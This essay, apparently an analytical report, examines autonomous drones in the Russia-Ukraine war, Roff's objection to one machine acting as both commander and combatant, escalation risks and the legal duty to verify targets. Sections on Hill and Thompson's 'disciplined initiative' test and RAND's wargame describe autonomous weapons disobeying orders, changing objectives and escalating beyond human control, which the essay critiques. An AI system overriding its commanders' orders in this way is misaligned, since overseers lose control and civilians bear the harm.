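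A rough calculation suggests that autonomous drones are a small share of Russia's Molniyas. Beskrestnov said in July 2026 that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds a month, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). If Russia sent one group of six autonomous Molniyas every day, that would be about 180 a month, or 0.6 per cent of 30,000. The daily group is an assumption, and Russia may send several times as many, but even five groups a day would be only 3 per cent. The 30,000 figure is also uncertain, because CSIS cites only about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2, one of the main models, in September 2025.

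Beskrestnov's statements suggest rapid growth from a low base. On 3 July, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) quoted him as saying that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia. But he has also said that autonomous target selection is in the early stages of combat testing on both sides, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. By September he was saying that Russia had put AI on its cheapest drone along the entire front.

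Ukraine has also gone beyond the Bakhmut test. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July that a drone with no radio link had chosen its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said the targets were fuel depots and military equipment, and that no civilians died. Ukraine had not put the drone into mass production. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade also uses Bumblebee drones, which can pick out a target within a base and fly with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). These drones could be level 1 or level 2, depending on whether a person names the target before launch.

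Later reports are mostly about development. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked a group of Russian freelancers using its Claude model to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The software could select targets, including a class called "person", and order a detonation without a human, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). Anthropic did not report that anyone had used the software in an attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's November list of killings by autonomous weapons named only Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia.

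How widely these weapons spread may depend more on their price than on their accuracy. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) argues that a force with enough cheap autonomous weapons can tolerate an error rate of 25 per cent. That may be true for a force that counts only the targets it destroys, but at that rate 1,000 drones would make about 250 wrong strikes.

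## The objection to making one machine both commander and combatant

In *The Strategic Robot Problem*, Heather Roff (2014) pointed out that much of the debate about autonomous weapons was over whether they could spare civilians. She argued that people should also look at how militaries set objectives and choose targets, because a machine that took over this work would cause a further problem. Better recognition software would reduce wrong strikes, but it would not answer this objection, which applies even to a weapon that never mistakes a truck for a launcher.

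### The argument step by step

1. Militaries identify potential targets by creating objectives and following a targeting process.
2. Making a target list in this way is therefore strategic.
3. A machine that makes its own list and attacks what is on it acts as commander as well as combatant.
4. This undermines the existing command structure and makes the humans in it redundant.
5. There are therefore practical and moral reasons for caution about giving weapons more autonomy.

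Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 follow Roff's abstract closely. Step 3 is a reconstruction. Roff writes in the abstract about letting a machine make target lists, and step 3 adds that the same machine also fights. The conclusion is modest, since she asks for caution, not a ban.

Step 2 can mean that making a list is strategic because somebody has to decide what the campaign should achieve, or because a single entry can affect the whole war. If a commander has approved every launcher of that model in the valley, a weapon that adds the fourth launcher to its list is not deciding what the campaign should achieve, but the strike could still have consequences far beyond the valley.

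Step 4 depends on what command involves. Cherry (2020), in *Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, quotes the US military's definition of command and control as the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over forces to accomplish a mission. A commander whose weapons write their own target lists keeps the authority but gives much less direction.

The claim that humans become redundant is more open to dispute. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) seems to conclude the opposite, that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation and that human involvement becomes more important as AI spreads. Both claims can be true, because a force can remove people from a process that still needs them.

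Roff's argument also avoids a common criticism. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds that nearly every critique of these weapons relies on their not being human, for example on their inability to feel compassion. None of the five steps mentions compassion. But anyone who defends those steps has to explain what a force would lose if a machine did the commander's work competently.

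### What separate roles provide

When a commander approves a target and somebody else attacks it, a second person has judged the target before anyone uses force. This helps most if the second person has information that the weapon lacks, such as that an aid convoy is using a nearby road that day. Somebody who sees only the weapon's image of the target and the software's label for it can add much less.

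A commander also sees the whole campaign. Staff may be leaving the fourth launcher alone because they expect its crew to lead them to an ammunition depot, or because they are saving their few remaining weapons for another attack. The software on a weapon in the valley has no information about either plan unless someone loaded it before launch.

Commanders can also call an attack off. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warned that if combat became too fast for people to follow, they might lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war. Separating the roles does not guarantee that an attack can be called off, since nobody can recall a missile aimed at one approved launcher once its link has failed. But that missile can attack only one target, while a group of weapons that keeps adding targets could go on attacking for hours after a ceasefire.

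Finally, someone must be responsible for the choice of target. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that it would be unfair to blame the engineers, the commander or the machine when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, gives the reply that this argument treats the weapon as an agent when it is a tool, so whoever launches it must make sure, as far as anyone can predict, that it will behave properly. He adds that existing weapons leave gaps in responsibility too. Nobody was held personally responsible when a US Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

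*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US military institute in Hawaii, goes further and argues that machines could make responsibility clearer. People under stress often cannot explain their decisions well, but software can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. That record would help an investigator work out whether the commander had approved too wide a class of launchers. It would help much less at level 4, where it would show in detail how the software, rather than a person, chose the objective.

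Two machines could also divide the work, with one choosing targets at headquarters and the other attacking them. Horowitz describes such a planning system, which nobody appears to have built, and worries that its programming could lead it to make choices that the people carrying them out could not predict. Using two machines would restore the wider view of the campaign and, if their software differed, some of the benefit of a second judgement. But no human would have chosen the targets. Combining the two roles in one machine is therefore a smaller part of the problem than having no human do the commander's work.

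### People who already do both

Militaries often make one person both commander and combatant. A submarine captain out of radio contact chooses which ship to attack and gives the order to fire. A patrol leader picks targets and shoots at them, and a pilot whose radio has failed may do the same. If this is acceptable for them, combining the roles cannot be wrong in every case.

But these people take on only a small part of the commander's role. The submarine captain attacks enemy warships because somebody else decided to fight a naval campaign, drew the patrol area and wrote the rules of engagement. That usually corresponds to level 2. A captain who attacked ports instead would exceed those orders and have to explain why. The examples therefore support level 2 well but level 4 poorly. They also all involve people, and a force may have reasons to leave a decision to a captain that it would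 not leave to software.

### Whether adding a launcher is strategy

Defenders of level 2 can agree that commanders should decide strategy but deny that adding one more launcher of an approved model is a strategic decision. Roff's later comments come close to this view. In a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, while discussing arms control rather than her earlier paper, she said that if a weapon attacks only tanks or a certain radar signal, its human designers have chosen the set of targets, though nobody knows which of them it will attack within its area. She expected militaries to keep some oversight, though it might take place far from the battlefield or long before the attack.

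In the same Carnegie Council interview, she gives the Allied defence against German V-1 flying bombs in 1944 as her example of the first autonomous weapon. Radar tracked each bomb, a computer worked out where to aim, and a fuse set off the shell when it came close. She says people only had to turn on the equipment and load the shells. It would be odd to say those guns had taken over command from anyone.

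Some Ukrainian weapons that keep attacking after being jammed may apply the same principle on the ground by using a library of permitted targets, as Horowitz explains in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Even Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, accepts in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit.

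The defence works for a narrow class of targets, but it leaves out part of the commander's role. A commander also decides what harm is acceptable, and approving a class of targets does not settle that for every place a target might be. Horowitz notes that Israel's Harpy will destroy a radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school. A commander can deal with this in advance only by choosing an area where radars are unlikely to be on places like schools.

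Approval also goes out of date. Suppose events that would make the commander withdraw it, such as friendly troops entering the valley, happen at random, on average once every two days. The chance that none has happened after t hours is then e^(−t/48). On these illustrative numbers, the approval still reflects what the commander wants 98 per cent of the time after an hour, 61 per cent after a day and only 3 per cent after a week. Roff raised this concern in the interview when she asked what happens if the fight on the ground changes after a force launches something it cannot recall. A weapon with a broad class of targets and a week to search for them therefore takes over much of the commander's role, even though it is still at level 2.

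### Machines that use initiative

Armies expect subordinates to use initiative when orders stop making sense. In *Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind*, Hill and Thompson (2016), who both taught at the US Army War College, base their case for machines that command themselves on this expectation. They propose five tests that autonomous weapons would have to pass, beginning with a hostage rescue in which robots must work faster than the best human teams and make fewer mistakes. Other tests require robots to improvise equipment and to invent new ways of fighting. The paratrooper test and the disciplined initiative test bear most directly on command.

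The paratrooper test is based on the night before the D-Day landings, when American paratroopers came down scattered across Normandy, out of contact with their commanders and one another. They formed improvised units and went after their objectives anyway. In Hill and Thompson's version, robots scattered in a place without communications must organise themselves into teams and achieve an objective.

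DARPA's CODE drones have already done some of this, though they could communicate with one another. A machine can also pass the paratrooper test without taking over the commander's role. If people set the objective and the classes of target beforehand, the robots only have to divide the tasks among themselves, which is level 2.

The disciplined initiative test goes much further. Robots receive orders that don't fit the situation on the battlefield, and they can't contact anyone, so they must decide whether to obey or find another approach. Hill and Thompson want to see two kinds of justified disobedience. A junior commander may change or exceed an objective because circumstances offer a larger gain, or may refuse an order that is illegal, immoral or too risky.

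At level 4, the machine can change its objective, for example by attacking air defences instead of the launchers to support a wider campaign. Hill and Thompson would allow this only if the change serves a higher objective than the one in the order. They argue that war is too uncertain for orders to stay valid and that other countries will develop such machines if the United States does not. They also think the United States would negotiate limits on these machines from a stronger position if it had its own.

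Hill and Thompson's essay describes what a useful machine would have to do, but contains no evidence that any machine can do it. They also do not explain how to judge whether a robot has passed the test of disciplined initiative, which depends on whether disobeying was justified. Two experienced officers could watch the same robot abandon the launchers and disagree about whether it had passed. The hostage test has a clearer standard, because observers can time the robots and count mistakes.

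The test also combines two abilities with very different risks. A force could reasonably want a weapon that holds fire when an order looks unlawful, but not one that chooses to fight in a different war because it judges that war better. The first ability is safer, much as removing targets from a list is safer than adding them.

Four months earlier, in an essay also called *Killer Robots*, Schieman (2016), a US Army strategist, had argued that the limits of machine cognition made autonomous weapons hard to control through a commander's intent. A commander's intent is the statement of purpose that subordinates follow when their orders no longer fit the situation. The argument is weaker now that models such as Scout AI's can turn a single command into a plan, so a lasting answer to Hill and Thompson has to apply to capable machines too.

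### How a human subordinate differs

A human subordinate shares much of the commander's context. An officer who has trained and served with a commander knows which risks the commander would accept, including many that nobody has written down. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that premature use of systems that cannot grasp context might lead to unintended escalation.

However, software can have an advantage when the context is written down. In the DASH-3 experiment, it retained 20 pages of new material that people forgot under pressure. Years of shared service mainly help the commander predict what the officer will do. DKI APCSS similarly says the ethical problem is that machines may not be predictable enough.

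Testing can make a machine's behaviour more predictable, but mainly at the lower levels. If a weapon makes no errors in 300 independent trials, its operators can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent in conditions like those of the trials. At level 2, testers can show the software launchers and trucks in many settings and count the mistakes. At level 4, they would need to test situations in which the original orders no longer make sense, and they cannot list those in advance. In the Carnegie Council interview, Roff says that writing requirements for how autonomous systems should behave is a big unsolved problem.

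Militaries can also punish human subordinates, which deters some wrongdoing, though machines may need less deterrence. Hilliker, a US Navy officer, points out in *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?* (2010) that a robot has no need to defend itself and can hold fire, even while taking hits, until it is sure of its target. It also has no dead friends to avenge. Hill and Thompson would give up part of this advantage by giving expensive robots some desire for self-preservation.

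Punishment also lets a military hold somebody to account after the harm is done. When a machine causes the harm, accountability falls on the commander, and Horowitz observes that this prospect would encourage commanders to use such weapons only when they are confident in them. Holding the commander accountable works fairly well if the commander chose the class of targets and the area, but badly if the machine chose the objective. In *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, Roff (2011) imagines a war in 2034 in which several American robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. She argues that nobody could hold the commanding officer responsible, because the officer did not know what the robots would do and could not control them.

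The hardest difference to remove is that a force can copy software. Suppose 1,000 officers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading an instruction. About ten will misread it, and almost never more than 25, so colleagues who understood it have a chance to notice. If 1,000 weapons run the same software and receive the same instruction in the same situation, there is a 99 per cent chance that none misreads it and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The average is ten misreadings either way, but an enemy would react very differently to 1,000 mistaken attacks in one night than to ten.

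Real weapons would fall between these extremes, because each one encounters a different scene. Officers also make shared mistakes, for example after a misleading briefing. Copying has an advantage too, since engineers who find a fault can correct it in every weapon they can still reach. But Hill and Thompson look forward to one artificial intelligence running many machines in the air, on land and at sea. That would make the problem worse, because a wrong judgement about the objective would affect all of them.

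### How one target can change a war

The consequences of a choice do not depend on the rank of whoever makes it. American officers use the phrase "strategic corporal" for a junior soldier whose mistake can damage a whole campaign, and Hilliker describes the armed robot as a new kind of corporal. Senior officers make such mistakes too. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down.

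The gravest cases involve nuclear weapons. Burgess Laird explains in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that Russia's air defences, early-warning radars and command networks serve its conventional forces and, in many cases, its nuclear forces. Laird imagines a war around 2030 in which NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive Russian troops out of the Baltic states. NATO sees this as an ordinary step in a conventional campaign, but Moscow could take it for the start of an attempt to disable its nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them while it still can.

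A weapon could cause this at level 2 even if it recognised every target correctly. Suppose a commander approves all air-defence radars of a certain type in a region, and 2 per cent of them also warn of nuclear attack. If the weapons destroy ten radars chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them also warned of nuclear attack is 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10). If they destroy 50, the chance is 64 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, but a radar's signal may not reveal who else relies on it. The launchers in the valley could raise the same problem, because some mobile launchers can fire either conventional or nuclear missiles.

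Countries can fear for their nuclear forces even before an attack. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a RAND working group worried that faster analysis of intelligence could convince countries their nuclear forces were vulnerable and push them into more drastic steps. Weapons that can search for mobile launchers and attack them without waiting for orders would give a country more reason to believe its forces were vulnerable.

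People can make the same mistake without machines. Acton (2018) writes that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on targets entangled with nuclear forces. In Laird's scenario, human planners chose to attack Kaliningrad's air defences, and crewed aircraft might have alarmed Moscow just as much. But if a weapon chooses each radar, the force loses the chance that somebody on the staff will recognise a particular one and ask a superior before the attack.

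At level 2, the commander can reduce the risk by leaving certain radars or regions out of the approval, as long as intelligence staff know which ones matter. Nobody has that opportunity at level 3. A weapon assigned to stop missile fire on the port might infer that early-warning radars help protect the launchers and add them as a new target class. Nobody would have thought to exclude the ones that are dangerous to attack, because attacks on radars were not expected at all.

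Laird also worries that if an enemy reduces its attacks to offer a pause for negotiations, weapons programmed to use every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a good time to attack. Humans find such signals hard to read too. NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, notes that the United States and China still lack a full understanding of how to signal deterrence to each other. But a commander who has heard that talks are under way can interpret a lull correctly, and that news can't reach a weapon without a communications link.

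### RAND's wargame

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, explored these risks in a wargame, which Wong, Yurchak and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that they wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at machine speed. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.

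The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring much. In the game, the conflict escalated until people died, and Wong recalls that the first deaths raised tensions and changed the rest of the game. The machines had escalated in ways that the humans did not expect and could not manage. RAND lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's results, and concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of a wish to de-escalate.

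Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, which is a different reason for delegating than jamming or a slow headquarters. If a software setting can raise a force's weapons from level 1 to level 2, a government might change it during a crisis to look determined, whether or not the new level suits the targets. Lowering it again could then look like backing down.

Some results were less alarming or had little to do with who chooses targets. Crewed systems seemed better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, but replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to allies.

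The game shows that such escalation is conceivable but gives little evidence of how likely it is. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. The conclusions come from one wargame in which every side had autonomous systems, and there was no game without them for comparison. The machines were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on what people assumed about them. The game also covered autonomous systems in general and did not compare weapons that keep to a fixed target list with weapons that change it, so it cannot show at which level the danger begins.

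CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a later study with a stronger design, a randomised trial of crisis games that the think tank ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The study addressed a different question, because it varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. A similar trial that varied how much weapons could add to their own target lists would test Roff's argument much better than any single game.

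Other specialists have drawn practical conclusions from the danger of escalation. After a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, participants favoured new safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refused to adopt them or broke them, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The Belfer Center at Harvard expects senior American policymakers to limit autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because it is hard to understand how advanced models work. If this forecast is right, political leaders would treat letting a weapon choose targets as a strategic decision, even if each choice of target looked tactical.

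### The levels at which the objection succeeds

For each level, the table shows whose view of the campaign guides a weapon that has lost its communications link, and what the commander can still be held responsible for.

| Level | View of the campaign | What the commander can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The commander's, as it was at launch | Attacking the approved target |
| 2 | The commander's, increasingly out of date as the search continues | How widely the approval was drawn |
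| 3 | The software decides how a new class of target fits in | Choosing the objective and relying on the software to interpret it |
| 4 | The software's | Launching the weapon |

Roff's objection fails at level 1, because the weapon carries out a commander's decision about a particular target. The weapon may hit the wrong vehicle, but that is a combat error, and the commander still chose the target.

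At level 2, the objection fails against weapons that, like the guns that shot down V-1s, attack a narrow class of targets in a small area for a short period. It becomes stronger as the class, area or period grows, because the commander then knows less about what the weapon will attack and what is nearby. It also has some force for a narrow class if attacking a single target could draw in nuclear forces. Adding such a target has strategic consequences even though the decision itself is not strategic, so a commander who cannot identify the dangerous targets beforehand has good reason to keep the whole class at level 1.

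The objection succeeds at level 3. Deciding that attacking missile trucks or radars would serve the objective is part of the commander's role, and the weapon would do it before any person had considered the harm. Some new target classes would be uncontroversial; most commanders sent to stop missile fire would probably approve of attacking the trucks that deliver the missiles. But the same reasoning can lead the software to add early-warning radars, and it would have to identify by itself which additions needed a superior's approval. A human subordinate can get this wrong too, but one officer's mistake does not automatically recur in every other unit.

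The objection succeeds even more clearly at level 4. Hill and Thompson are right that orders can become useless and that good officers sometimes depart from them. A force accepts such departures because it can predict its officers reasonably well, limit how many units follow their mistakes and hold them to account afterwards. No test yet provides comparable assurance about a machine that changes its own objective.

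Machines could still provide suggestions at both levels. If a weapon reports the missile trucks and a person at headquarters adds them to the list, the force benefits from what the software detected and a human remains in command. But if the link is down, the trucks will probably get away.

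## The legal duty to verify targets and who bears it

The law of armed conflict requires the people behind an attack to verify the target first. This creates a legal problem for a commander who lets a weapon add a launcher that nobody knew about when the weapon took off. Lawyers disagree about whether software can verify targets in place of people.

### The rules on adding a target

Under the rule of distinction, a force may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A missile launcher qualifies by its nature, while an ordinary truck qualifies only if an army is using it or plans to.

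Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law sets no number for "excessive", and it judges an attack by what the attacker could reasonably expect, not by what happened. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker expects a strike to kill five civilians, but it unpredictably kills 15. The strike was lawful if five deaths would not have been excessive.

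Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to respect the other two rules. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong or the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Software that ranks launchers only by military value, as in the earlier three-weapon example, does not apply this last rule.

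The law requires attackers to make an effort to verify targets, but does not require that they always succeed. The governments that negotiated the Protocol rejected a draft saying that attackers "shall ensure" they had identified the target correctly, because Britain and others thought this was unrealistic. Hitting a truck by mistake is therefore not automatically a breach, but it is if the attackers skipped a feasible check or went ahead despite too much doubt.

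Russia and Ukraine have both joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are among the states that have not. Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, still applies to them. Schmitt and Thurnher treat the main rules of Article 57 as custom. According to Cherry and Johnson's *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the United States accepts distinction and proportionality as custom and requires its forces to take feasible precautions.

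The United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, as military objectives, but other lawyers dispute this. Whether it would be lawful for a weapon to add an oil terminal to its target list might therefore depend on whose interpretation is applied.

### Who planned or decided

At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that these duties could realistically bind only senior commanders. Most states now read them more broadly, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). Britain's military manual applies them to everyone from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. The duties bind anyone who has any discretion in how the attack is carried out.

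By that test, several people planned the attack on the fourth launcher. A commander approved the class, the area and the period. Staff built the target profile and set how close a match had to be, and an officer chose when and where to launch. None of them knew about this particular vehicle. The weapon selected it, but under the US Defense Department's law of war manual, the duties fall on people even when a weapon determines facts for itself. States negotiating at the United Nations also place the duties on people in a draft text from June 2026.

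It is settled that people keep their legal duties when they hand a task to a machine. There is also broad agreement that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could use it discriminately in the circumstances it was designed for. A weapon designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell civilians from fighters. The same weapon might not be if its designers intended it for places without civilians and its operators could keep it there. Cherry and Johnson, two American military lawyers, give the high seas and uninhabited deserts as examples.

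The dispute is over when people must verify targets and whether software may do part of that work. The answers depend largely on what counts as "the attack".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law, treats an attack as starting when someone activates the weapon. Sari reports that, in the ICRC's view, only people may decide whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must assess every strike the weapon could make, throughout its area and for as long as it operates, before activating it.

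In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Nathan Wood also places the attack at launch, but for a different reason. He argues that a machine cannot attack anyone in the legal sense because it does not act but only "executes processes", much as an artillery shell follows the path on which a crew fired it. Distinction therefore governs what people do with a weapon, and a weapon that sometimes mistakes trucks for launchers may be lawful to use in one place and unlawful in another. Wood adds that if such a weapon would harm fewer civilians than the alternative, the law may require a commander to use it.

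The argument is strongest when a human has already picked the target, as in Wood's example of an enemy command post, and weaker when the weapon has to find one. The Protocol also bans attacks not directed at "a specific military objective". If the launch is the attack, the commander must be able to name the objective, and it cannot be a launcher nobody knew about. A commander with good intelligence that launchers were hiding in the valley could reply that the search was directed at them. It would be much harder to name a specific objective for the test near Bakhmut, where the drones, according to their maker, attacked whatever they recognised.

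### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari, a professor of international law, reads the duty as applying to each individual target. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and an attack is on particular objects rather than a class of objects. In Sari's example, knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry.

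State practice and case law support this reading. Under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, a force must keep reassessing a target until it attacks, even if the target is on an approved list. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over attacks on Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the kind of zone in which they took place, and asked who had been targeted in each incident. By the same reasoning, a commander's approval of a valley does not make everything in it a lawful target.

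Sari divides verification into four parts:

1. gathering information about the possible target;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. deciding whether the target is a military objective in law;
4. confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the first three parts describe.

With Israel's Harpy, people do part of the verification before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. The weapon does most of the rest. This task is modest because the Harpy recognises a radar by the same signal that makes the radar a target. It dives as soon as it confirms the match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

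Sari contrasts this with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by their appearance. The hypothetical weapon searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and tracks the target it selects until impact. More can go wrong because appearance is only a stand-in for what makes an object a lawful target. If the weapon also adjusted its own target profiles as it learned, it would begin to change the legal decision that people had made before launch.

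In both cases the fourth part has to wait, because at launch there is no particular object to confirm. Sari concludes that the ICRC's position leads to a dilemma. If people must finish every legal assessment before launch, no weapon that picks its own targets can be lawful, a result that a few scholars accept but the ICRC and most states do not. The alternative is to let software do some of the verifying, and Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that forbids it. The article places the duty on people without specifying which tools they must use.

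This account of what a commander cannot know at launch is convincing, but it weakens the ICRC's position less than it seems to, because knowing that a class of objects is military can be nearly the same as knowing that each object in it is. Nobody needed to inspect each V-1 flying bomb to know that it was a military objective. A commander who has good reason to believe that everything matching the target profile in a small area is military has come close to verifying each target in advance. The ICRC's approach can therefore permit narrowly limited weapons and rule out broad ones, which is why it wants restrictions on targets, area and duration.

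Sari thinks people must verify a target when they could do so more reliably than the machine, all else being equal, unless the delay would destroy the military advantage. Delegation is therefore easier to justify for a launcher that leaves within minutes than for a depot. This approach also has a gap, because it requires only feasible checks, and a force partly decides what is feasible when it buys its weapons. If it buys only weapons without a data link, a human check after launch will never be feasible.

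The duty to choose the least harmful weapon closes part of this gap. Schmitt and Thurnher, like Cherry and Johnson, write that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if an available human-controlled one would do the job with less expected harm to civilians and without undue risk to the force. The duty covers only available weapons, so it does not require a commander to use one that the force never bought.

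### How certain the attacker must be

States disagree on how much doubt about a target should rule out an attack. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, planners should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, which many lawyers consider unrealistic. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial, and the United States asks for an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks a single threshold is a mistake because the certainty required should depend on what the attacker stands to gain and the harm a wrong identification would cause.

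Some weapons would fail even the fairly lenient test of "more likely than not". In the earlier example of a district with 1,000 trucks, a vehicle that matched the profile once had only a 32 per cent chance of being a launcher. The weapon could not calculate that chance unless somebody had told it roughly how many trucks to expect, so its operators may need to estimate civilian traffic before launch to meet their own duty to verify targets.

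Schmitt and Thurnher propose that a weapon should hold fire whenever a reasonable person with the same information would. They think software could quantify doubt, for example by treating a small figure as a possible child and lowering its estimate of the chance that the figure is a combatant. People would still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and a limit that suits an intense battle might be unreasonable in a quiet district. The attacker must also use any sensor that would help verify the target, on the weapon or elsewhere, if that is militarily feasible. A force attacking launchers, for example, might have to send a surveillance drone to narrow down their location before it releases the weapon.

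### When the proportionality judgement gets old

Suppose a commander judges that destroying one launcher would justify up to three expected civilian deaths. Suppose also that each launcher has a one in ten chance of being parked beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill 20 people, and otherwise has nobody nearby. The average is two deaths per strike, which is within the commander's limit. But if the weapons destroy ten launchers, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one strike kills 20 people (1 − 0.9^10).

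A commander who treated the launch as one attack and looked only at the average would approve it. The ICRC's approach would not allow this, because it applies to every strike the weapon could make. Sari would not allow it either, arguing that nobody can weigh the harm against the advantage until there is a specific target. On either view, the commander needs an area without such flats or a weapon that can recognise them and hold fire.

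Cherry and Johnson write that a commander's approval lasts only as long as the attack would still be proportionate, up to the moment it happens. If new information changes the expected harm, commanders have to reconsider. Their account works well when a commander can reach the weapon. When jamming has cut the link, headquarters can receive a report that displaced families have entered the valley but can't relay it to the weapon.

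A weapon can observe some changes itself, and might detect a bus that has stopped beside the launcher. It is much less able to observe a change in military advantage, which depends on the rest of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that destroying a command post and killing five civilians in the strike yields more military advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. A weapon that took off before the enemy's front collapsed would still be using the earlier estimate of that advantage.

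Schmitt and Thurnher suggest giving the weapon a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, such as one civilian for a tank during intense fighting. A commander who thought even that too high would not use the weapon. They also expect later software to raise the limit by itself, for example if it finds many tanks together or sees a tank heading for the front. This is much more troubling, because a weapon that raised its own limit would take over part of the commander's role even if it attacked only approved classes of target. Schmitt and Thurnher expect people to keep making the decision for the near future.

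Sari describes two other options. People could make the judgement after the weapon has found its target, which requires a communications link and takes time. Or the weapon could break off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that no one has to make the judgement. The second option is more practical for a weapon out of contact, but it would let many targets escape. Avoiding all damage to civilian property would be harder still, because most places have a house, a wall or a parked car.

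### The launcher at each level

The table applies these rules to the four levels of delegation.

| Level | What the commander can verify before launch | What only the weapon can observe | Whether the earlier proportionality judgement holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the second launcher has moved | This launcher is a military objective | Whether the vehicle it finds is the same one, and what is beside it | Only if the new position is no more dangerous to civilians than the commander allowed for |
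| 2: the fourth launcher | This model is a military objective, and roughly who lives in the area | Whether this vehicle is a launcher, and who is near it | Only if it covered the worst place in the area and little has changed |
| 3: a truck bringing missiles | Stopping the missile fire is a lawful aim | Whether the truck is a military objective at all | Nobody made one for trucks |
| 4: air defences, for a wider campaign | Almost nothing about the eventual targets | Everything about the target | Nobody made one |

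Level 1 is legally easier than the other levels, but it still carries risk. If the second launcher has driven two miles and parked beside a school, it is still a lawful target, but the commander judged the risk to civilians at a different place. The weapon could therefore identify the launcher correctly and still carry out an unlawful attack.

The largest legal change comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, a person has decided that launchers are military objectives, and the weapon identifies which objects are launchers. At level 3, the weapon also has to determine whether a truck has become a military objective because of how the enemy uses it, which is the third of Sari's four parts. On Sari's account, software could do all four parts if it verified targets to the required standard and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. No public test has shown a weapon doing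 this for a class that nobody approved, so a commander would currently have little basis for relying on it.

### Blame for a machine's choice

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one. This adds to Sparrow's worry, often called the "responsibility gap", that nobody could fairly be blamed for what such a weapon does.

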